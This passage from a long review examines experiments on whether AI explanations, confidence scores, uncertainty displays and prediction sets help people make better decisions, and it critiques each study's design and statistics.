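*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports one of the first of these experiments. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About 80 people saw each display, and each person judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The model, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, was right on 87 per cent of the test reviews. Participants without help were right on 51 per cent, no better than guessing.

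The model's label raised participants' accuracy to 61.9 per cent. When the label came with a heat map that shaded the ten most heavily weighted words, accuracy was 72.5 per cent. The heat map seems to have added more than ten points, but the task almost guaranteed some gain. If a person is guessing and the AI is usually right, anything that makes her agree with it more often also makes her more accurate.

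The agreement figures show how much of the gain this accounts for. People who saw the label and heat map agreed with the model on 78.7 per cent of reviews. Had they picked at random which labels to accept, they would have been right about the reviews where they accepted a correct label and those where they rejected a wrong one:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71 per cent

Their actual accuracy was only about a point higher. The heat map made people follow the model more but barely helped them tell its correct labels from its wrong ones.

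Lai and Tan also tried a fake heat map that shaded random words. It contained no information about the review, but it still raised agreement with the model, to 73.4 per cent. Agreement was five points higher with the real heat map, so people did respond to its content. But participants were most accurate, at 74.6 per cent, when they saw no explanation, only a sentence stating that the model was about 87 per cent accurate. They did not take in the number very carefully. When Lai and Tan falsely told participants that the model was only 50 per cent accurate, they still agreed with it more than people who saw no figure. This effect disappeared when participants were also told that the model was correct 5 times out of 10.

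### Tasks where people have something to contribute

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 crowd workers predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a person had a high income. People can do both tasks better than chance on their own. Each worker judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after every one. The AI was right on about 69 per cent of the reoffending cases and 84 per cent of the income cases. The explanation was an anchor, a short if-then rule that names a few facts about the person that are enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are.

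On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people who worked alone, but adding a rule to explain the prediction did not significantly improve accuracy further. On the reoffending task, people who worked alone were right 63.7 per cent of the time, and neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was the same with and without the explanation. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help did better than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanation.

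On the income task, the group with explanations clearly did better than the group with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a prediction-only group, they would have wrongly credited the explanations for the improvement.

They also argue that the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of practical importance. It was large enough to detect the medium-sized effect they planned for. But individual scores varied by about 9 points around the average, so with 50 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The experiment would usually fail to detect a gain of 3 points, which is about what the 2025 follow-up with dermatologists found. The result rules out a large benefit on these tasks, but not a small one.

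### A transparent model and its visible mistake

An anchor is a reconstruction made after the prediction, which could explain the disappointing result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out that explanation by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. It used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the fixed amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from the display.

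In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because in every group it was more accurate on average than the participants.

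The researchers also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which the model greatly overprices because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's workings, including this amount, still stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

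In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and revises the estimate to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. This time, participants who could see how the model worked were no worse than the others at correcting the price of the mispriced apartment.

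Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first forces them to look at it. They tested this on another 800 people. Some screens included a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no message, but made almost no difference when there was one. All four experiments are consistent with information overload, although the evidence comes from the prices people gave, not from a record of what they looked at.

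### Making people think before they see the advice

By 2021, researchers had reason to think that explanations made overreliance worse. Bansal and others had tested explanations and confidence scores on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. One proposed remedy came from medicine, where cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, interrupt a doctor's first impression.

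Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour as the explanation for each. It was right on 75 per cent of meals. On the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

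Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. In some cases, they also saw a note of the AI's confidence when it was low. The others had to answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two, not a reported result.

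| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong | Meals where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Forcing people to think first more than tripled the share of the AI's errors they avoided, from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI managed 49 per cent on the same meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people who had to think first also rejected more of the AI's good suggestions. Forcing would therefore be useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one. The experiment doesn't show what the explanations themselves contributed, since no group saw the suggestions without them.

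### Making the answer cheap to check

Forcing is also unpopular. Buçinca's participants did best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They proposed a different cause of overreliance: people can scrutinise an AI's answer, but often judge that it isn't worth the effort.

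This cost-benefit account comes from behavioural economics. A person can either rely on the AI, which takes no effort, or engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer. She chooses the option with the better balance of reward and effort. Suppose an AI finds the exit of a maze 80 per cent of the time, and a correct answer is worth 10 points to her. Accepting its answer without checking it brings 8 points on average. Engaging brings 10 points minus the effort, so it is better only if she counts the effort as a loss of less than 2 points. An explanation reduces overreliance only when it brings the effort below that limit.

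| Situation (invented numbers) | Effort to solve the maze | Effort to check the explanation | What she does without the explanation | What she does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, clear explanation | 1 | 1 | Solves it | Solves or checks it |
| Hard maze, clear explanation | 6 | 1 | Accepts the AI's answer | Checks it |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation | 6 | 5 | Accepts the AI's answer | Accepts the AI's answer |
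| Hard maze, confusing explanation, answer worth 40 | 6 | 5 | Solves it | Checks it |

Real people vary in how much they mind effort, so an experiment should show gradual shifts in these directions instead of everyone changing at once.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them through mazes. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, which matches the earlier null results. As the mazes became harder, explanations reduced this overreliance, especially when they were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money. In the last study, which used a method from psychology to express mental effort in money, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the maze was harder.

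The account also suggests why earlier experiments found so little. In two of them, the explanation did not make the AI's answer easier to check. In one, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In the other, they guessed the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the calories of each ingredient, which are as hard to judge as the total.

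An account like this can become impossible to refute if researchers infer effort from the behaviour that effort is supposed to explain. The last maze study partly avoids this problem because it measures the value of an explanation separately from overreliance. The clearest evidence against the account would be that people accept wrong answers just as often when checking is quick and mistakes have serious consequences. In the maze studies, people accepted wrong answers less often under those conditions, but the task was tracing a path, which everybody knows how to do.

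Some older results are harder to reconcile with this account. Lai and Tan's random heat map did not make a review easier to judge or an error more consequential, so the account predicts no change, yet agreement with the AI rose. In the apartment experiments, everyone could see the number of bathrooms, but people who could also see the model's workings corrected its price less. The extra numbers may have made the error take more effort to notice, which would fit the account, but nobody measured that effort. A simpler reading is that effort is one of several influences, and that an explanation, regardless of its content, can also make an AI look competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that trust plays a part they did not study.

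### Whether explanations change minds for the better

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73 per cent. Participants were right on 65.5 per cent of cases in their first choices and 72.3 per cent in their final choices. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw a feature attribution, as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

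The researchers tested whether participants were paying attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation that told them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed a standard attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction. People who decided within seconds were about as accurate as those who took longer, so the participants were not careless in general. But in the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with every participant's initial choice, and across all cases people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Many people seem to read an explanation only when it contradicts them.

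When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43 per cent of the time. Compared with no explanation, the text explanation multiplied the odds of a switch by about 6.5 (plausible range 2 to 22), and the bar chart multiplied them by about 5. Highlights had no clear effect. How people responded to the text depended strongly on their prior experience with AI.

| Share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer | They were right and the AI was wrong | They were wrong and the AI was right |
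|---|---|---|
| All participants | 34% | 48% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 73% | 77% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 37% | 51% |

The text persuaded inexperienced participants almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced participants who read such text behaved much like the average participant, so the text had no obvious benefit for them either. They also spent about four times as long on their final choice as people with no explanation. On the cost-benefit account, more engagement should mean fewer accepted errors. But the extra time gave people more exposure to the AI's argument and no way to test it, because reading that a student's grades mattered most doesn't verify that she will drop out.

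The comparison between formats has a serious weakness. Spillner and colleagues used suggestions fixed in advance in the first round, then switched to a trained model for the second, when they collected the text and bar-chart data. The difference in persuasion may therefore come partly from the change of AI. The researchers also designed the study to answer other questions, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

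Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested directly whether explanations cause harmful switches, from a right first answer to a wrong one. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and randomly assigned about half of them to see a feature attribution with the AI's answer. The underlying model was 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants made on average one harmful switch and 0.6 helpful ones, so they would have done better to ignore the AI.

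Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. With their other attitudes held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Overall, perceived transparency was associated with almost identical increases in harmful and helpful switches.

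The evidence that explanations cause the harm is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was 0.105. In a sample of 200, a correlation at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The stronger links were between behaviour and attitudes, which the researchers measured in a questionnaire after the 12 tasks rather than assigning at random. Some participants may therefore have reported more trust because they had just followed the AI several times.

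### Learning when to hand a decision over

An explanation can also change what a person believes about her own ability. Suppose an expert thinks she is right 80 per cent of the time but is right 60 per cent of the time, and an AI is right 70 per cent of the time. If she can hand cases to the AI, she will keep too many. A better estimate of the AI's accuracy won't help her much while she still overrates her own.

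*Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments on this problem, in which experts made repeated predictions for money and could delegate any case to an AI. Some of them first received explanations of how the AI made its predictions. Their confidence then matched their performance more closely, and they delegated more often and more effectively.

The effect appeared only when the explanations showed experts that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less confident. This corrected overconfidence, but it could also make people who were performing well less confident, and they might then hand over cases they would have got right.

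These experts and Spillner's inexperienced participants both gave up their own judgement more readily. Whether that improves decisions depends largely on how good the AI is compared with the person. Lai and Tan's participants were guessing and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, so deferring to it nearly always helped. Matschak's AI was no better than a coin toss, so deferring to it could not help on average. A designer who knows that the AI is much more accurate than its users can expect some benefit from almost any persuasive display. If the two are closely matched, an explanation will improve decisions only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and there is little sign of such an explanation in these experiments outside the maze tasks.

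### Learning, contesting and debugging

All these experiments measure the effect of one display on one task, usually over a single short session. A doctor may use the same system for years and may learn to anticipate its predictions. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had worked with the transparent two-feature model began to make first guesses close to its predictions before seeing them, presumably because they had learned the price per bathroom and per square foot. Over months, such users might also learn where the model fails. Or they might stop reading the explanations, as most of Spillner's participants did when the AI agreed with them. Sessions of 15 or 50 cases are too short to show which is more likely.

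The experiments also measure only the person who makes the decision. Someone who has been refused a loan may need an explanation to learn which facts counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake in her records or show that the lender relied on something it had no right to consider. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the example of policymakers who want assurance that a model used in court does not depend on race or a proxy for it. An explanation could serve these purposes well even if it never made a loan officer or a judge more accurate.

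Explanations can also be used for debugging, which accuracy on individual cases doesn't measure. In the apartment experiments, the researchers needed a test apartment that the model would misprice. They found one by reading the model's workings and noticing that the value it put on extra bathrooms was unreasonably high. The researchers were looking for a weakness in the model as a whole, and this figure was enough for them to predict the error. The participants saw the same figure but did not use it to correct the price.

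## Experiments that add a probability, an interval or a set of options

In theory, a calibrated probability takes less effort to use than an explanation. Researchers tested such estimates with pilots and in weather forecasts well before the current wave of AI.

### Pilots and an aid that could be wrong

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it stall, and a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may respond in a way that makes the problem worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that recommended an action. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who used them did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display recommended an action.

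In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an aid that used a neural network to detect icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated continually. A presentation published by the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, describes the confidence display as a trend display that showed the current level next to its recent history.

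Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that didn't work. The display may have helped in this way because low confidence gives a pilot whose first response has failed a reason to suspect that the aid misread the icing, and so to try something else. The display showed both the level of confidence and its trend, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two the pilots used.

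### Road salt and the chance of frost

In experiments on weather forecasts, researchers can make sure that the probabilities are well calibrated. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) studied decisions made with such forecasts in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral dissertation that Joslyn supervised, describes three road-salting experiments in detail.

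In these experiments, students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. As with the biopsy decision, salting is the better choice when the expected penalty exceeds the cost of salting, which happens when the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17 per cent. Students who managed their budget well earned a few real dollars.

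The first experiment tested four kinds of forecast on 304 students. The average forecast error was about 3.3°F for half of the nights, and LeClerc doubled it for the other half. He scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck with the weather on any one night didn't affect the score. The table shows students' shortfall per night from the best possible decisions when the more accurate forecasts came first.

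| What the forecast included | Shortfall with accurate forecasts | Shortfall with inaccurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and a percentage ("a 20% chance") | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $89 | $320 |
| Temperature and a recommendation to salt or not | $127 | $459 |

With accurate forecasts, showing the chance of frost as a percentage or frequency reduced the shortfall by about a third. With inaccurate forecasts, everyone did worse, but the results of students who saw the chance of frost worsened less. A forecast of 34°F implies a higher chance of frost when forecasts are less accurate, and the temperature alone does not convey this. LeClerc looked at nights when salting was the right choice under both kinds of forecast. Students who knew the chance of frost salted on 64 per cent of these nights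 with accurate forecasts and 72 per cent with inaccurate ones. Among the other students, the share fell from 63 to 58 per cent.

More surprisingly, students given recommendations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature. The recommendations followed the 17 per cent rule, so a student who always obeyed them would have had no shortfall, but students evidently ignored many of them.

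LeClerc suspected that students wanted reasons for the advice. In a second experiment, with 169 new students, some read a derivation of the 17 per cent rule and others read why following the advice would benefit them in the long run, even if it looked wrong on particular nights. Neither explanation significantly improved decisions or trust, although a percentage with no explanation had clearly helped in the same game. Unlike a heat map, which shows the evidence for a particular case, both explanations covered the rule behind all the advice.

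### People use probabilities without the right threshold

The students who did better with probabilities were not applying the expected-cost rule. In the first experiment, only 2 of the 155 who saw a percentage or frequency mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who reported a percentage cut-off gave an average of about 31 per cent, nearly double the correct figure.

When the chance of frost was just below the threshold for salting, between 10 and 16 per cent, students who saw the percentage salted the roads needlessly on 10 per cent of nights, compared with 30 per cent for students who saw only the temperature. When the chance was just above the threshold, between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted on 65 per cent of nights, compared with 51 per cent for the others. A chance of one in five seems small, and seeing the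 percentage made it easier to dismiss. The same error would be serious for a doctor whose threshold for acting is 5 per cent.

LeClerc tested showing the probability and the recommendation together in his third experiment, with 178 students. Compared with the temperature alone, the combination saved $87 a night when the probability was given as a percentage and $67 when it was given as a frequency. He concluded that the combination kept the strengths of both. The evidence for that is thin, because the experiment had no group with the probability alone. Also, students with the percentage and the advice still failed to salt on 60 per cent of the nights just above the threshold, compared with 55 per cent for students with the temperature alone.

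A more serious limitation is that the figures in the table come only from the 150 students who saw accurate forecasts first. Probabilities helped those students, but among the 134 who began with inaccurate forecasts, the four kinds of forecast made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. This second group also trusted the accurate forecasts less than the first group did. The same might happen at a clinic if a model performs poorly in its first weeks.

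Other weather experiments had similar results. In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2012), Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues paid undergraduates at Exeter to pick the most probable temperature outcome up to five days ahead. Students who saw uncertainty information chose better on average, and they answered faster with a graph than with a table. LeClerc and Joslyn also ran a version of the salting game with 354 students to study false alarms. PR Newswire reported the result under the title *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

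### When the stated confidence is wrong

LeClerc's probabilities matched the weather, but an AI model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how this mismatch affects users. In their first experiment, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three choices. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence varied by group, at 60, 70 or 80 per cent.

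| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40 per cent of the benefit of its advice. People with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Here a person has reason to give way to the AI only if its stated confidence is higher than her own, so someone who is 65 per cent sure of her answer has reason to give way if the AI's stated confidence is 70 per cent, but not if it is 60.

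After a practice phase, participants said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly, slightly fewer than expected from random guessing. Most people thought the confidence scores were appropriate, and trust in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

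In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three-quarters then described the AI's confidence correctly. People with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. They came to trust the AI's answers less, as well as its percentages, when they could have just subtracted ten points from each percentage. The answers were as accurate as in the first experiment. The information and feedback did not significantly improve the final results.

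These results make developers responsible for calibration, because users can't easily detect that a model is miscalibrated, and telling them makes them use its good answers less well. But calibration is not enough. In the card game of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, players made poor use of probabilities that were well calibrated but did not fit what they had seen.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

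If people give good advice too little weight, an exaggerated confidence score might correct the error. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks, each with two possible answers: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. The researchers used the average answer of earlier participants in place of an AI's advice. It was right about 80 per cent of the time and roughly calibrated.

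| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% |

The advice helped on every task, but participants would have done better to copy it. They left their answer essentially unchanged about half the time. From several thousand such responses, Vodrahalli and colleagues trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice and another to predict how far she would move. They then searched for the change to the stated confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. The change never alters which answer the AI recommends, only how sure it appears:

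odds shown = (original odds)^α × e^β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the user sees the original confidence. Raising β to 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 60 per cent becomes 80 per cent and 90 per cent becomes 96 per cent. Vodrahalli and colleagues found, in simulations and then in tests with new participants, that people could give better final answers when shown confidence altered this way than when shown calibrated confidence.

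The obvious objection is that this misinforms the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead people and write that the methods are not suitable for practical use. They aimed to show that a model that performs best on its own may not be best for the person who uses it.

The method can also cause harm in practice when one error is much worse than the other, because it optimises the accuracy of a two-way answer and distorts the probabilities people need to weigh the two errors. Suppose, in the skin example, that the model gives a lesion a 92 per cent chance of being benign. With β = 1, the doctor sees 97 per cent. If she only has to name the likelier diagnosis, the exaggeration does no harm and may stop her from wrongly overruling the model. But if she takes a biopsy whenever the risk of melanoma exceeds 5 per cent, she sees a risk of 3 per cent and sends home a patient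 whose real risk is 8 per cent.

The results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose overconfident AI reduced the gain from advice. But Li and colleagues inflated confidence by a set amount, while Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the change to the measured behaviour of people who were following good advice too rarely. Participants in the Vodrahalli study also received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to find out that the scores were inflated. Regular users might learn to discount the scores, and then the developer would have to exaggerate further.

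Multicalibration also adapts the display to the user but keeps the probabilities true. In the card game, however, it brought only a small gain.

### Showing the range of possible outcomes

A single percentage suits a question with two possible answers, but someone waiting for a bus cares about a range of possible arrival times. Intervals are the traditional way to show such a range, although Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that even researchers misread 95 per cent intervals. As with prediction sets, the usual mistake is to apply an average rate to a single case.

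Kay's 2016 thesis, *Designing for User-facing Uncertainty in Everyday Sensing and Prediction*, introduced an alternative called a quantile dotplot. It replaces a smooth probability curve with a small number of dots, each of which stands for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents a 5 per cent chance. If two dots lie to the left of the time at which a passenger can reach the stop, she has a 10 per cent chance of missing the bus. People can take in a few dots at a glance, and Kay found that the display made their estimates of probability about 15 per cent more precise. However, a person who reads a probability accurately can still apply the wrong threshold to it, as the salting students did.

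Prabhudesai and others reported in 2023 that fuller displays of uncertainty made lay users slow down when making decisions with AI, think more analytically and rely less on the model when it was wrong. Marusich and others found in two online experiments that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the model was about each case than when they saw the prediction alone. Several different displays of uncertainty had this effect.

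### The user's own confidence

To use an AI's stated confidence well, a user has to compare it with her own chance of being right. Someone who overrates her own answers, like the overconfident experts who delegated too few cases, will reject better answers from an AI even if its stated confidence is accurate.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore tried to calibrate the person. They measured her miscalibration with the expected calibration error, a standard measure for models. It sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin between confidence and accuracy:

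expected calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If someone makes half of her predictions with 90 per cent confidence and half with 60 per cent, and is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

In the first of three studies, people predicted incomes, rated their own confidence, saw the AI's suggestion with or without a confidence score, and answered again. Error rates were significantly higher when their confidence did not match their correctness. The second study removed the AI and compared three ways to calibrate people's confidence: considering the opposite answer, treating each prediction as a bet, and receiving feedback on their calibration. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found considering the opposite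 more demanding and liked it less.

In the third study, participants again received AI advice. People with better-calibrated self-confidence performed better and rejected less of the AI's correct advice, but they accepted as much of its wrong advice as before. This may be because calibration mainly reduced overconfidence. People who doubt themselves more will defer to the AI more often, which helps when it is right but doesn't help them recognize when it is wrong. A confidence score for the AI's predictions could help with that, but only if the scores are lower for the cases it gets wrong.

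### Lists of possible answers

Prediction sets are best suited to questions with many possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from conformal sets on questions with ten or twenty possible answers. Babbar and others (2022) had earlier compared conformal sets with single predictions, but they picked the images by hand to bring out the differences.

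Cresswell and colleagues preregistered their study and recruited 450 people for three tasks. Depending on the task, participants named objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, chose the emotion in online comments, or decided what kind of thing a highlighted name referred to, such as a politician or a sports team. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to work alone, 50 to see the model's three most likely answers and 50 to see a conformal set. They matched the two kinds of list to contain the correct answer equally often. Everyone was told the correct answer after each trial.

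| Task | Accuracy of the model's top answer | Average length of conformal set | Advantage of conformal sets over no help | Advantage of conformal sets over lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 options) | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions (10 options) | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names (20 options) | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns give the difference in average accuracy in standard deviations across participants. All six differences were statistically significant. On emotions, people with conformal sets were right 59.1 per cent of the time and people with lists of three 55.4 per cent. On objects, all three groups were more accurate than the model (83.3 per cent), but on names all three were less accurate than the model (91.1 per cent).

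The result is fairly robust. Cresswell and colleagues departed from their registered plan by replacing a data set that turned out to contain many non-English posts and by using a simpler statistical test. Neither change seems likely to have produced the advantage. Nor can it be explained by how often the options included the true answer, because the conformal sets did so slightly less often than the lists of three. However, conformal sets made people significantly faster only on the naming task.

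The sets were shorter on average, and their length also indicated the model's uncertainty, but the comparison does not show how much each of these advantages helped. A follow-up with 50 more people used longer sets for the emotions task, averaging 2.77 options, and accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent. People did about as well as before with sets of any given length, but fewer sets had a single option, where people did best. Much of the benefit of conformal sets therefore seems to come from cases in which the model's confidence is high enough for a single option.

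A confidence score would also identify those cases. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's probabilities and the order of its answers, so people with lists of three could not tell a near-certain first choice from two unlikely alternatives. The trial shows that a list of varying length is better than an unranked list of fixed length, but not that a set is better than a probability, or even a single answer. In the emotion task, always accepting the model's top answer would have been right 67.2 per cent of the time, eight percentage points more than people achieved with the sets.

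The display could also mislead participants. For the emotions task, the screen stated a 92 per cent probability that the answer was one of those listed. That figure is only an average, and the researchers warn that it may not hold for cases with long sets. Participants chose from conformal sets at almost exactly the stated rate, which suggests that they took it seriously. They could have relied on it too much in the cases where the model's predictions were most uncertain.

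An image-labelling study by Zhang and co-authors in 2024 compared conformal sets with single predictions and fixed-length lists. On familiar kinds of images, people were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. On images unlike those the model had trained on, the sets helped more than the other displays, especially when they were short. The coverage guarantee does not apply to such images, so the sets must have helped for another reason. Most likely, the model's first answer is often wrong on these images, and seeing an alternative can remind the user of the right one. If so, sets are most useful where the model is weak and the user can recognise an answer that she might not have thought of.

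### Forcing the user to choose from the list

In all these trials, people could reject the whole list. Straitouri and others proposed in 2023 that the system should forbid this. The user's accuracy is then a simple product:

accuracy = Pr(true answer is in the set) × Pr(she picks it, if it is there)

A longer list raises the first factor and usually lowers the second. The figures below are invented.

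| How often the set contains the truth | How often she picks it when it is there | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 79% |
| 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 85% | 94% | 80% |

The designer can search for the error rate that gives the best product, which here lies near the middle row. The designer then uses data on how people choose to decide in advance when the user should trust the set. She doesn't have to make that decision herself, so the set no longer has to inform her about the model's uncertainty.

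The 2023 proposal relied on simulated experts, as Cresswell and colleagues point out. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment on people and found that those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could go outside it. In 2025, Straitouri and others extended the idea to a series of decisions, in a game about containing wildfires where an AI narrowed the player's available moves. Players with this help did much better than players without it and slightly better than the AI alone, so they achieved complementary performance.

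These gains are averages, and a user who must choose from the set cannot answer correctly when it omits the right answer. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the model was particularly bad at recognising bandages, batteries and blankets, and people shown its sets tended to do worse on those objects than people without help, even though they were free to disagree. A doctor who had to choose from sets like those of Mehrtens and colleagues, which were least reliable for melanomas, would miss some melanomas that she could have recognised on her own.

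## Experiments that compare explanations with confidence scores directly

To compare explanations with probabilities, researchers have to test both on the same decisions, with the same model. In separate studies, knowing the chance of frost helped students decide when to salt the roads, and seeing how a pricing model worked did not help people value apartments. The tasks, models and participants all differed, so these results don't show that probabilities work better than explanations.

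### Predicting who earns more than $50,000

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, made an early comparison of this kind. Crowd workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw how many people in ten with each characteristic earned that much, to make up for their lack of expertise. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. A correct answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2.

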